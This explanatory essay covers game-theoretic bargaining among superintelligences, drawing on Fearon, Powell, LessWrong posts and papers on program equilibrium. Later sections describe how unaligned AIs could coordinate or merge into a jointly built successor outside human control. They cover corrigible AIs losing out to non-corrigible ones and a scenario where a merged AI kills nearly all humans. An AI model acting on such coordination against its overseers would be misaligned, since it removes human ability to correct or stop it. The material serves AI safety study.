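# Why superintelligences with different goals might make deals instead of fighting, and the strategy-stealing assumption

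## Paperclip maximizers, friendly AIs and what makes a deal efficient

A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at planning, science and strategy. If several superintelligences with different goals existed at once, they would have to settle who gets to use the matter and energy within reach, either by fighting over it or by agreeing to divide it. One of them might be acting on humanity's behalf, or none might, so how they settle this affects how much of the future goes to anything humans care about.

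One claim among AI safety researchers is that superintelligences with different goals would rather bargain than fight, because fighting destroys resources each side could have used. Another, the strategy-stealing assumption, is that agents of similar power can copy each other's ways of gaining influence, so each side's share of the future roughly matches its share of the starting resources.

The idea that superintelligences might make deals instead of fighting and the strategy-stealing assumption both took shape largely on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded it, argued in *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* (2009) that rational agents can coordinate whenever they expect to do better by coordinating. He thought this held even for AIs with entirely different goals and designers, provided each knew enough about how the other reasoned. On SL4, an older mailing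 list, Wei Dai and Tim Freeman proposed that two comparable AIs could work out how a fight would go and then contract for a similar result without the waste. In June 2017, a commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it), said that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, since neither can trust what the other reveals about itself. Slepnev answered, "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war". The exchange reminded another reader of James Fearon, a political scientist who had asked why states with rational leaders fight at all. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave that assumption its name and builds on an earlier argument by Jessica Taylor about coalitions.

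### Three agents

The best known of this literature's deliberately silly examples comes from Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal.

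A staple maximizer is identical to a paperclip maximizer except that it maximizes staples. Steve Petersen notes in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that "maximize paperclips" is a badly underspecified goal, and asks, among other things, whether staples would count. In the examples that follow, they do not, and neither maximizer places any value on what the other makes. Both are unaligned AIs, meaning that their goals are not what humans want.

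The third agent is a friendly AI, one that pursues what humans value. Its goal is much harder to write down. Bostrom recommends friendliness as the top goal for a superintelligence, but leaves open how to understand it and how to share its benefits among different people and nonhuman creatures. To think about bargaining, we only need to suppose that the friendly AI would rather use a galaxy for something other than paperclips.

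These three agents can stand in for a very large class of agents. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, the argument would also apply to an AI that wanted to compute digits of pi or maximize one company's share price. The paper also defends the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things, such as raw materials and energy, are useful to nearly all of them. The three agents therefore compete because each could use the same resources, such as iron, and not because they disagree about which goal is better.

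This also means that the two unaligned AIs are not natural allies against humanity. The paperclip maximizer values matter spent on staples no more than matter spent on hospitals. Negotiation can change what each AI gets, but it is unlikely to change the goals of any of the three. Bostrom argues that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into an agent that wants Y, because that would make X less likely.

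### Indifference and malice

A paperclip maximizer would be extremely dangerous to humans, but it would not want them to suffer. It acts, in Petersen's words, from its own values "rather than any actual malice". It would harm people only because they are in its way or made of atoms it can use.

Yudkowsky built a thought experiment around this indifference in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). Four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. Producing it requires working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which can turn the substance into paperclips. Each side chooses once, with no later dealings, whether to cooperate or grab extra for itself, and grabbing destroys some of the supply. If both cooperate, 2 billion people live and the maximizer gains 2 paperclips. If only the humans grab, 3 billion live and it gains none. If only the maximizer grabs,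 nobody lives and it gains 3. If both grab, 1 billion live and it gains 1.

The payoffs, a billion lives against a couple of paperclips, are meant to be infuriating. But the maximizer in the story feels no pleasure or pain at gaining or losing paperclips, and it cares as little about human deaths as humans care about its paperclip count. Both sides still prefer the outcome where both cooperate to the one where both defect. Two parties can therefore agree that one result is better than another even if they have nothing in common and no goodwill toward each other.

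In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate, whether or not they hate each other. When agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, the paper calls it miscoordination.

### Expected utility

An AI deciding whether to fight usually won't be certain who would win, so it needs a way to compare a gamble with a sure thing. The standard way is to calculate the expected utility of each action. The agent gives each possible outcome a score, called its utility, based on how much it prefers that outcome. It then multiplies each score by the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and adds up the results. On this account, a rational agent picks the action with the highest total.

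The best choice under uncertainty depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps you dry, which scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home scores 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking the umbrella is better. If the scores are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the outcomes rank in the same order. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it is better.

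Utility in this sense doesn't have to mean pleasure or self-interest. Someone who would rather give to charity than dine out also has a utility function. The paperclip maximizer has an unusually simple one, the number of paperclips. Twice the matter makes twice the paperclips, which is twice the utility. Human preferences tend not to work like that. The encyclopedia cites Daniel Bernoulli's observation that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance at 20,000, while a pauper should not, because the first few thousand ducats matter so much more to the pauper than the next few thousand.

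### A hundred units to divide

Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a friendly AI have 100 units of resources to divide. A fight would destroy half of them, and the winner would take the remaining 50. The paperclip maximizer would have a 60% chance of winning. Assume for now that each AI's utility is the number of units it ends up with.

The disagreement point is what each party expects to get if they make no deal. Here they would fight, so the paperclip maximizer expects 0.6 × 50 = 30 units and the friendly AI expects 0.4 × 50 = 20. Neither will knowingly accept a deal that gives it less.

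The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to its disagreement point. The paperclip maximizer prefers a deal if it gets more than 30 units. The friendly AI needs more than 20, which leaves less than 80 for its rival. So any division that gives the paperclip maximizer between 30 and 80 units, and the friendly AI the rest, is better for both than fighting. *The puzzle of war* does a similar calculation for human armies, with a prize of 10 million gold pieces, chances of winning of 60% and 40%, and war costs of 2 million for each side. Any split that gives the stronger side at least 4 million and the weaker side at least 2 million is at least as good for both as war.

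An outcome is Pareto-efficient (after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto) when no other possible outcome is better for one party and worse for none. Fighting fails this test, since a 60–40 division gives both sides more than they expect from a fight. But a deal can fail it too, and an outcome can pass without being one that both sides would accept:

| Outcome | Paperclip maximizer | Friendly AI | Do both prefer it to fighting? | Pareto-efficient? |
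|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight (expected result) | 30 | 20 | – | No |
| Deal that leaves 10 units idle | 60 | 30 | Yes | No |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Lopsided deal | 79 | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| Paperclips take everything | 100 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Friendly AI takes everything | 0 | 100 | No | Yes |

The units in the example are interchangeable. When resources differ, a deal can use all of them and still be inefficient. Suppose 50 of the units are metal and 50 are farmland. A unit of metal is worth 3 to the paperclip maximizer and 1 to the friendly AI, and a unit of farmland is worth 1 to the maximizer and 3 to the friendly AI. If they split both resources evenly, nothing is wasted and each gets 25 × 3 + 25 × 1 = 100. If the maximizer takes all the metal and the friendly AI takes all the farmland, each gets 150.

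The bargaining range also depends on the shape of the utility functions. If the friendly AI's utility is instead the square root of its units, the first few units count for far more than the last few. A 40% chance of 50 units now has an expected utility of 0.4 × √50, about 2.83, which is what it would get from just 8 units for certain. The friendly AI would therefore accept anything above 8 in place of a fight, and the bargaining range widens so that the paperclip maximizer could get nearly 92. The odds and the destruction have not changed, but the friendly AI has more to fear from ending up with nothing, and a hard bargainer could exploit that.

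The bargaining range also depends on the agents being indifferent to each other rather than malicious. Suppose each agent cared only about its lead over the other, so that its utility was its own units minus its rival's. In a fight, the paperclip maximizer would expect to lead by 10. It would prefer a 60–40 division, which would put it ahead by 20, but its rival would rather fight and trail by 10 on average. Whatever raises one side's score lowers the other's by the same amount, so no deal can be better for both, and the bargaining range is empty. The agents in the two claims, by contrast, care only about their own units, so a staple maximizer that has to give up 60 units does not care whether they become paperclips or vanish.

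### Efficient for whom?

An outcome can be Pareto-efficient without being good. The row where paperclips take everything is efficient because giving the friendly AI even one unit would mean fewer paperclips, which would make the paperclip maximizer worse off. Humanity gets nothing, but that doesn't affect whether the outcome is efficient.

An inefficient outcome can also be far better for humans than an efficient one. If the friendly AI held 90 units and the last 10 burned up, the result would be inefficient, since either party could have used those 10. Most people would still readily choose it over the paperclip universe. The same is true of Yudkowsky's dilemma. Of its four outcomes, only the one where both sides grab is inefficient. The outcome where all four billion patients die and the maximizer gains 3 paperclips is efficient, and so is the one that saves two billion.

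The Pareto test is this permissive because it judges each party's gains and losses only by that party's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if utility measures one agent's preferences, there is no clear way to say that 10 units of Alice's utility equal 10 of Bob's. The Pareto test avoids this problem, so we can show that both sides would rather not fight without deciding how many paperclips a human life is worth. But we can't use it to rank two efficient outcomes, because moving from one to the other always leaves someone worse off.

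Even among the deals both sides would accept, efficiency does little to determine how they split the resources. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) considers the natural suggestion that each side should get a share proportional to its chance of winning, which is 60–40 in the example above. Many other splits would also improve on fighting. The post observes that if a fight would be costly enough, each side can point out that both would do better than fighting even if that side got everything. In the hundred-unit example, a fight that destroyed everything would put both disagreement points at zero, so 99–1 and 1–99 would both lie inside the bargaining range, despite the large difference in the friendly AI's share.

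Christiano expects agents with diverse preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise there would be changes that all of them would prefer. He adds that this isn't obvious, because bargaining can fail. If the agents do reach an efficient outcome, the strategy-stealing assumption is an attempt to answer which one it will be.

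## Why both sides can gain by dividing resources instead of fighting

A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer each want everything, so it is natural to expect them to fight until only one is left. But when a rival of similar strength also wants everything, neither can simply have it. Each can gamble on winning a damaged prize, or accept a share of an undamaged one. The argument for accepting the share has four premises:

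1. Fighting destroys something that both sides could have used.
2. The two sides agree on who would probably win.
3. They can divide the prize, or raffle it.
4. They would keep a deal once they had made it.

If all four are true, there is at least one deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and both can count on getting what they agreed to.

### Fearon's puzzle

The argument comes from the study of war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that even a leader who gains from a war would have gained more by getting the same settlement without fighting, because war destroys lives and resources. Most historians and political scientists had seen little mystery in wars that leaders chose deliberately, since those leaders had weighed the likely losses and thought the gamble worthwhile. Fearon's argument makes these wars puzzling, because both sides know in advance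 that fighting will bring losses and could avoid them by agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

In his model, two states, A and B, dispute a territory. A deal gives A a share x, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it), and B the rest. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes the whole territory, but the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers a deal if x is more than p − c_A. B keeps 1 − x, so it prefers a deal if x is less than p + c_B. Both sides prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to war, and this bargaining range always exists because both costs are above zero.

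Fearon illustrates this with two people bargaining over $100. Each can refuse to bargain and pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each person between $31 and $69. The costs in the formula are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs even if a war between them would do little damage.

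The same reasoning applies to agents that aren't states. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that agents with different values who are competing for power may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. In a 2017 reply on LessWrong, Slepnev turned Fearon's question into a prediction that sufficiently rational agents never go to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He accepts that peace would be better for both but doubts that they would achieve it, because they might disagree about the odds of winning or be unable to trust each other's promises.

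### A fight that destroys 20 units

The paperclip maximizer and the friendly AI again have 100 units to divide, and the paperclip maximizer has a 60% chance of winning a fight. This time a fight destroys 20 units instead of half of them, so the winner gets 80. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 units on average to the paperclip maximizer and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to the friendly AI. So every division that gives the paperclip maximizer between 48 and 68 units is better for both than fighting.

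Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a general version of this set-up, in which war destroys a fraction d of the prize. War is then worth p(1 − d) to one side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. These add up to 1 − d, so the bargaining range is exactly as wide as the fraction that war would destroy. Changing the odds moves the range without shrinking it:

| Paperclip maximizer's chance of winning | Units destroyed | War is worth, to the paperclip maximizer | War is worth, to the friendly AI | Paperclip maximizer's share in a deal both prefer |
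|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 |
| 60% | 2 | 58.8 | 39.2 | 58.8 to 60.8 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 95% | 20 | 76 | 4 | 76 to 96 |

Both sides can therefore gain from a deal even if they are not evenly matched. In the last row, the friendly AI would have to give up at least 76 units to avoid a fight. It would keep up to 24 units, which is much less than an even split would give it, but fighting is worth only 4 units to it.

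Powell points out that this argument implies that if both sides know the odds and costs of war, the side facing a demand should always concede what its rival could expect from fighting, however much that is, because it keeps everything saved by avoiding war. He thinks this fits some history badly. In 1939, for example, Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted. Powell concludes that something other than ignorance must be able to cause wars, and his main candidate is that states cannot bind themselves to keep their promises.

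In the model, the attacker's expected gain isn't enough to explain a war. Suppose the paperclip maximizer now holds 40 of the 100 units. War is worth 48 to it, so it would rather attack than keep what it has. But if the friendly AI hands over 10 units, they hold 50 each, which is more than either expects from a war. The friendly AI ends up with 10 fewer units than it had, but it couldn't have kept them in peace. At most one of the two can prefer war to its current holdings, because those holdings add up to 100 and the values of war add up to 80.

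A division inside the range also gives neither side a reason to break the deal, even if nobody enforces it, as long as the odds and the damage stay the same. After a 60–40 split, the paperclip maximizer would hold 60 units and could expect 48 from fighting, while the friendly AI would hold 40 and could expect 32. Trust matters more if power is shifting, or if the deal itself gives one side an advantage in a later fight.

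The argument so far assumes that each side is a single agent that suffers the losses from its own decisions. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that a superintelligence might also have parts with different interests, so the part that chooses war could leave the others to suffer the losses. If a military subsystem stood to gain 10 units from a war in which the rest of the AI would lose 22, the subsystem might start it, even though the AI as a whole would lose 12.

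### Agreeing about the odds

So far both sides have put the paperclip maximizer's chances of winning at 60%. If each side is optimistic about its own chances, the two estimates add up to more than 100% and the bargaining range shrinks. Suppose the paperclip maximizer gives itself a 70% chance and the friendly AI gives itself 50%. Because war destroys a fifth of the 100 units, they value war at 56 and 40 units, which leaves a bargaining range of four units. If they give themselves 90% and 60%, they value war at 72 and 48 units. These add up to 120, so no division of 100 units can give both sides as much as they expect from war. With this much destruction, the range disappears once the two estimates add up to 125%.

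Fearon considers three reasons why leaders might disagree about the odds. They might be biased, for example by believing their own propaganda about the courage of their troops. They might find war so complicated that their analysts reach different conclusions from the same facts. Or each side might know something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its own weapons. He agrees with the economist John Harsanyi that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same probabilities, so only private information can explain disagreement between them. A related theorem by Robert Aumann says that rational agents who know each other to be rational can't knowingly keep different estimates.

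Slepnev argued that war happens only because two agents have different beliefs about how it would go, so at least one has a false belief that is hurting it. Sufficiently rational agents would agree about the likely outcome and divide the resources in that proportion. In the example, the paperclip maximizer would get 60 units and the friendly AI would get 40, which is inside the range.

Other commenters objected that agents facing a possible war have good reason to hide information or exaggerate their strength, and that Aumann's theorem assumes the agents start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Slepnev thought superintelligences could find ways to share their information. To handle different priors, he pointed out that someone who thinks a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads makes the same decisions as someone who thinks it is fair but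 cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads as about what happens if it lands tails. We can therefore describe two agents with different priors as sharing a prior but caring different amounts about each possible world, and they can trade by giving each agent more in the worlds it cares about most. One reader doubted that this rescaling would still work when decisions have complicated consequences.

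He also suggested replacing the war with a smaller or simulated one. The two AIs could fight over 1% of the universe and agree that the winner gets the rest too. If the small war, like the full one, destroyed a fifth of what was fought over, the winner would get 99.8 of the 100 units. A paperclip maximizer that gives itself a 90% chance of winning would expect about 89.8 units from the small war, against 72 from a full war. A friendly AI that gives itself a 60% chance would expect about 59.9, against 48. Both prefer the small war, even though they are as overconfident as before and no guaranteed division would satisfy them both. But they have to agree that the small war would predict the result of the large one, and the loser has to hand over the rest of the universe.

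Slepnev acknowledged that his bar for "sufficiently rational" was high. It includes the ability to make commitments that others can check, where a commitment is a promise or threat that an agent has made itself unable to break. This makes his claim much easier to defend but less informative about actual superintelligences, since a very capable AI might still be unable to make commitments that others can check.

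### Attitudes to risk

The calculations above assume that utility rises linearly with resources, which makes an agent risk-neutral, so it values a 50% chance of 80 units the same as a certain 40. Fearon's proof also covers risk-averse agents, which prefer the certain amount. Risk-averse agents could both gain from a deal even if war destroyed nothing. If each AI's utility were the square root of its units, a 60% chance of winning an undamaged 100 units would be worth only a certain 36 to the paperclip maximizer, and the friendly AI's 40% chance would be worth only a certain 16. Both would therefore do better than by fighting if they agreed on any division that gave the paperclip maximizer between 36 and 84 units.

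Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes using this effect deliberately, by training AIs to be risk-averse about resources so that humans could pay unaligned ones not to rebel. A risk-neutral paperclip maximizer with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment. The paper compares it with an AI whose utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This function rises quickly and then flattens just below 1, so the AI would value owning the universe barely more than owning $1,000. It would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of everything.

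Risk-seeking agents are harder to satisfy. Suppose each AI's utility is the square of the resources it ends up with, so that doubling its resources makes it four times as well off:

| | Paperclip maximizer | Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of war, with 80 units for the winner | 0.6 × 80² = 3,840 | 0.4 × 80² = 2,560 |
| Sure amount with the same utility | 62 units | 50.6 units |
| Expected utility of a 60–40 lottery for all 100 units | 0.6 × 100² = 6,000 | 0.4 × 100² = 4,000 |

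The paperclip maximizer won't accept a guaranteed share of less than 62 units, and the friendly AI won't accept less than 50.6. These minimums add up to 112.6 units, but there are only 100. The bargaining range is therefore empty, because no guaranteed division is better than war for both.

The two AIs can still both gain by drawing lots for the undamaged 100 units. If the paperclip maximizer has a 60% chance in the lottery, each AI is as likely to win as in a war, but the winner gets 100 units instead of 80. Any agents that want more resources rather than less would prefer this to war, whatever their attitude to risk. In this example, any lottery that gives the paperclip maximizer between a 38.4% and a 74.4% chance is better for both than fighting, so the odds don't have to match those of the war.

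In this example, the sure deals disappear only if both AIs are unusually fond of gambling. If only the paperclip maximizer has squared utility, it will accept no less than 62 units and a risk-neutral friendly AI no less than 32, so a deal that gives the paperclip maximizer 65 satisfies both. Fearon doubts that many state leaders have been this risk-seeking, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who accepts one bet after another until the state is gone. Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI might not resemble human leaders in its attitude to risk.

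### Indivisible prizes

Sometimes only one side can have what they are fighting over. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. One commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a case where the prize is one agent's head.

Fearon accepts that indivisible prizes could in principle cause a war between rational states, but does not think they explain many wars. The side that gives up the prize can usually receive something else in return. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, and Mafia dons apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families without fighting. Two claimants could have taken turns on the Spanish throne, but alternating kings would have broken too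 many conventions. Fearon thinks such obstacles usually come from domestic politics and not from the prize itself.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes aren't a separate explanation for war. Fighting over such a prize already leaves the outcome to chance, and it also causes damage. If the 100 units in the example were a single machine that only one AI could use, the paperclip maximizer would have a 60% chance of winning a machine worth 80 after the fighting. Drawing lots at the same odds would give it a 60% chance of a machine worth 100. Powell compares this to two companies that choose binding arbitration because it gives each about the same chance of winning as a court would, at a lower cost. He credits Fearon with pointing out, in private correspondence, that the argument also applies to risk-seeking states.

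If a deal can benefit both sides despite an indivisible prize or a taste for risk, the harder problem is getting the loser of a lottery to accept the result. A sure 60–40 division leaves each AI with more than it could expect from attacking, but a lottery leaves one of them with nothing. In the risk-neutral case, a paperclip maximizer that had just lost the draw could still expect 48 units from starting a war, and a friendly AI that had lost could expect 32. Both would want to hold the lottery, but the loser would then want to ignore the result. Agents that could commit to accepting the result would avoid this problem.

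Without commitments, a stronger loser is more tempted to ignore the result. *Parity Promotes Peace* discusses the Oracle at Delphi, whose priestess gave effectively random answers to yes-or-no questions about political disputes. Greek city-states abided by the answers partly because they thought they came from Apollo. But the arrangement also depended on a rough balance of power, because between evenly matched cities, the losses from a war could outweigh anything the loser might gain by defying the Oracle. A city sure of winning a war would have had less reason to accept an unwelcome answer.

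### When fighting is not a loss

Fighting can destroy resources without destroying anything the two sides value. Suppose a war over 100 units of resources would destroy 20 and leave the winner with 80. Each AI wants to build one enormous structure that needs 75 units, and has no use for more. No division could give both of them 75, and a lottery for all 100 would give each AI the same chance of finishing its structure as a war would. War would leave neither AI worse off, so they would have no reason to avoid it. If the structure needed 90 units, the winner of a war couldn't build it, and both AIs would do better with a lottery.

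One side could also be so strong that it would lose very little by fighting. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the AI's losses from conflict with humans as something that can be zero. In the hundred-unit example, a deal is still possible when one side would lose nothing by fighting, as long as the other side would lose something. But the stronger side then gains only what the weaker side offers to avoid war.

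An agent might also want the fight itself. Fearon explicitly excludes states that enjoy fighting "for its own sake, as a consumption good". If the paperclip maximizer valued the experience of war as much as 25 extra units, war would be worth 73 to it, and the friendly AI would offer at most 68.

Spite is a more plausible source of trouble. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. This includes a general wish to harm others, hostility toward a particular group, and a desire to punish wrongdoers. An agent that punishes only to deter future wrongdoing is not spiteful in this sense. A spiteful agent has more reason to fight, because it minds the destruction of resources less if its rival also loses them, and because it finds winning more attractive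 when the rival ends up with less.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, call a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would prefer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) Spite could remove every deal only if the conflict were not costly in this sense, meaning that every alternative was no better than fighting for at least one of the agents. The hundred-unit example shows how strongly opposed the agents' preferences would have to be for that to happen.

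Suppose each AI counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of half a unit to itself. War, which was worth 48 to the paperclip maximizer and 32 to the friendly AI, is now worth 48 − 16 = 32 and 32 − 24 = 8. Both prefer a deal to war if it gives the paperclip maximizer between about 54.7 and 61.3 units, a range a third as wide as before. If each AI counts its rival's units at 0.9, the range narrows to about 57.5 to 58.5. It disappears only when both count a rival's unit as heavily as their own, so that each cares only about its lead.

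If only one agent is spiteful, a deal exists as long as that agent cares about its own resources at all. A paperclip maximizer that disliked its rival's gains as much as it liked its own would want at least 58 units, and a friendly AI with no spite would give up as many as 68. If the paperclip maximizer disliked its rival's gains four times as much as it liked its own, it would still accept anything above 64. The friendly AI could always keep just over the 32 units it expected from war and offer the paperclip maximizer nearly all of the 20 units that peace would save.

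So a reputation for spite can benefit an agent, because others concede more to avoid a fight. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could produce spiteful AIs by rewarding this reputation. Training might also produce them by rewarding agents for outscoring each other, since harming a rival then helps as much as improving, or by having AIs imitate people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Macé and colleagues note that few humans want to do serious harm to others unconditionally, but that the desire to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere, and that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

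An AI with the same tendency might bargain calmly with a stranger but refuse any settlement with an agent it thought had cheated. Weaker spite mainly makes deals more fragile. If each AI counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of 0.9 units, the deals both would accept span a range of only about one unit. If each also overestimated its own chance of winning by just one percentage point, there would be no deal both would accept.

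## How superintelligences could make a deal binding, and on what terms

Two people who sign a contract can usually rely on a court to enforce it. States have no such court above them, which is Powell's main explanation for why they sometimes fight even when they know the odds. Superintelligences would have no such court either. But unlike a head of state, an AI is a computer program, so a rival might be able to read its code, run a copy of it or help write its replacement.

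### Reading each other's code

Suppose the paperclip maximizer and the friendly AI have agreed to disarm. Each would do best if it alone kept its weapons, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

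Suppose each side submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other first. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each side, such that no side could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest way to get cooperation in such an equilibrium is for both sides to submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both sides then get 3. If the paperclip maximizer submits anything else, the friendly AI's program defects and the paperclip maximizer gets at most 1. That includes a program written to keep its weapons secretly, because the friendly AI's program would detect the difference before choosing.

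This arrangement is very fragile. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space in one of the programs would break it. So would rewriting one of them as "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate", which means the same thing. Two superintelligences from different companies would differ far more than these programs do.

It would be better to check what the other program does than how its code is written. A program could do this by running the other, but if both start that way, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others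 copy it. A program that always defects against this one gets 4 1% of the time and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.03, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating.

Another approach is for each program to cooperate only if it can prove that the other will too, as a group that included Christiano and Yudkowsky described in 2014. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a later version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

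It is less obvious what DupocBot does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to depend on what the other can prove about the first, and so on forever. In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The argument goes like this:

1. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself".
2. If P had a short enough proof, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
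3. The proof system can establish step 2 just by examining DupocBot's code.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
5. So a proof of P exists. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a version with a limit also works if DupocBot can search through long enough proofs. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation.

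Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither side gains by being the only one to change. Reading code also leaves the terms of a deal open. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a general result, called a folk theorem, that programs which read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure for itself. In the example where war is worth 48 units to the paperclip maximizer and 32 to the friendly AI, such programs could hold both sides to a 50–50 or a 67–33 split.

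An AI could also make its promises credible by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that promises to reward a person, Alice, if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice expects this, so she is mean instead. If the AI had first changed its goals so that it would hate to break its word, and Alice could observe the change, she could have believed the promise. This is an exception to Bostrom's argument that a rational agent won't change its top goal. Others might treat a paperclip maximizer so much better after such a change that it ends up with more paperclips.

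### Building a successor together

Two AIs could go further and replace themselves with a single AI that has an agreed goal. An early proposal, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting employees to act in the owners' interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

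A merger of this kind, which some writers call a value handshake, might go as follows:

1. The two AIs agree on a design for the successor, including its goal.
2. They build it together in a place they can both watch, and each inspects every part.
3. They hand over their resources a little at a time, and each checks that the other is keeping up.
4. Both of the original AIs shut down.

The main advantage is that each AI only has to understand the successor, not the other AI's mind, and they can design the successor to be easy to check. Handing over resources gradually also limits what either could gain by cheating. Suppose each AI starts with 50 units, and they design the successor to side with whichever of them keeps to the schedule. Halfway through, each holds 25 units and the successor holds 50. An AI that breaks the deal then has 25 units against the 75 held by the other AI and the successor.

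In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs will probably coordinate more cheaply than humans can, and on a larger scale, for example by merging. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live comfortably among much more capable robots if the robots used the same laws to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on those laws for protection.

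One common proposal for building friendly AIs is to make them corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change how they work. Dai pointed out that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that isn't, since the humans overseeing it would also need to be able to shut down the successor. If merging is a big advantage, corrigible AIs could lose out to AIs that aren't corrigible.

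The best-known fictional merger is in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both unaligned and have somewhat different goals. They propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 inherits a compromise between the two AIs' goals, but the two governments believe it will want both countries to flourish, and America replaces the old AI on its chips under international monitoring. The deal spares the two AIs a war, but Consensus-1 spreads factories across the Earth and in 2030 kills nearly all humans, who were never a party to the deal.

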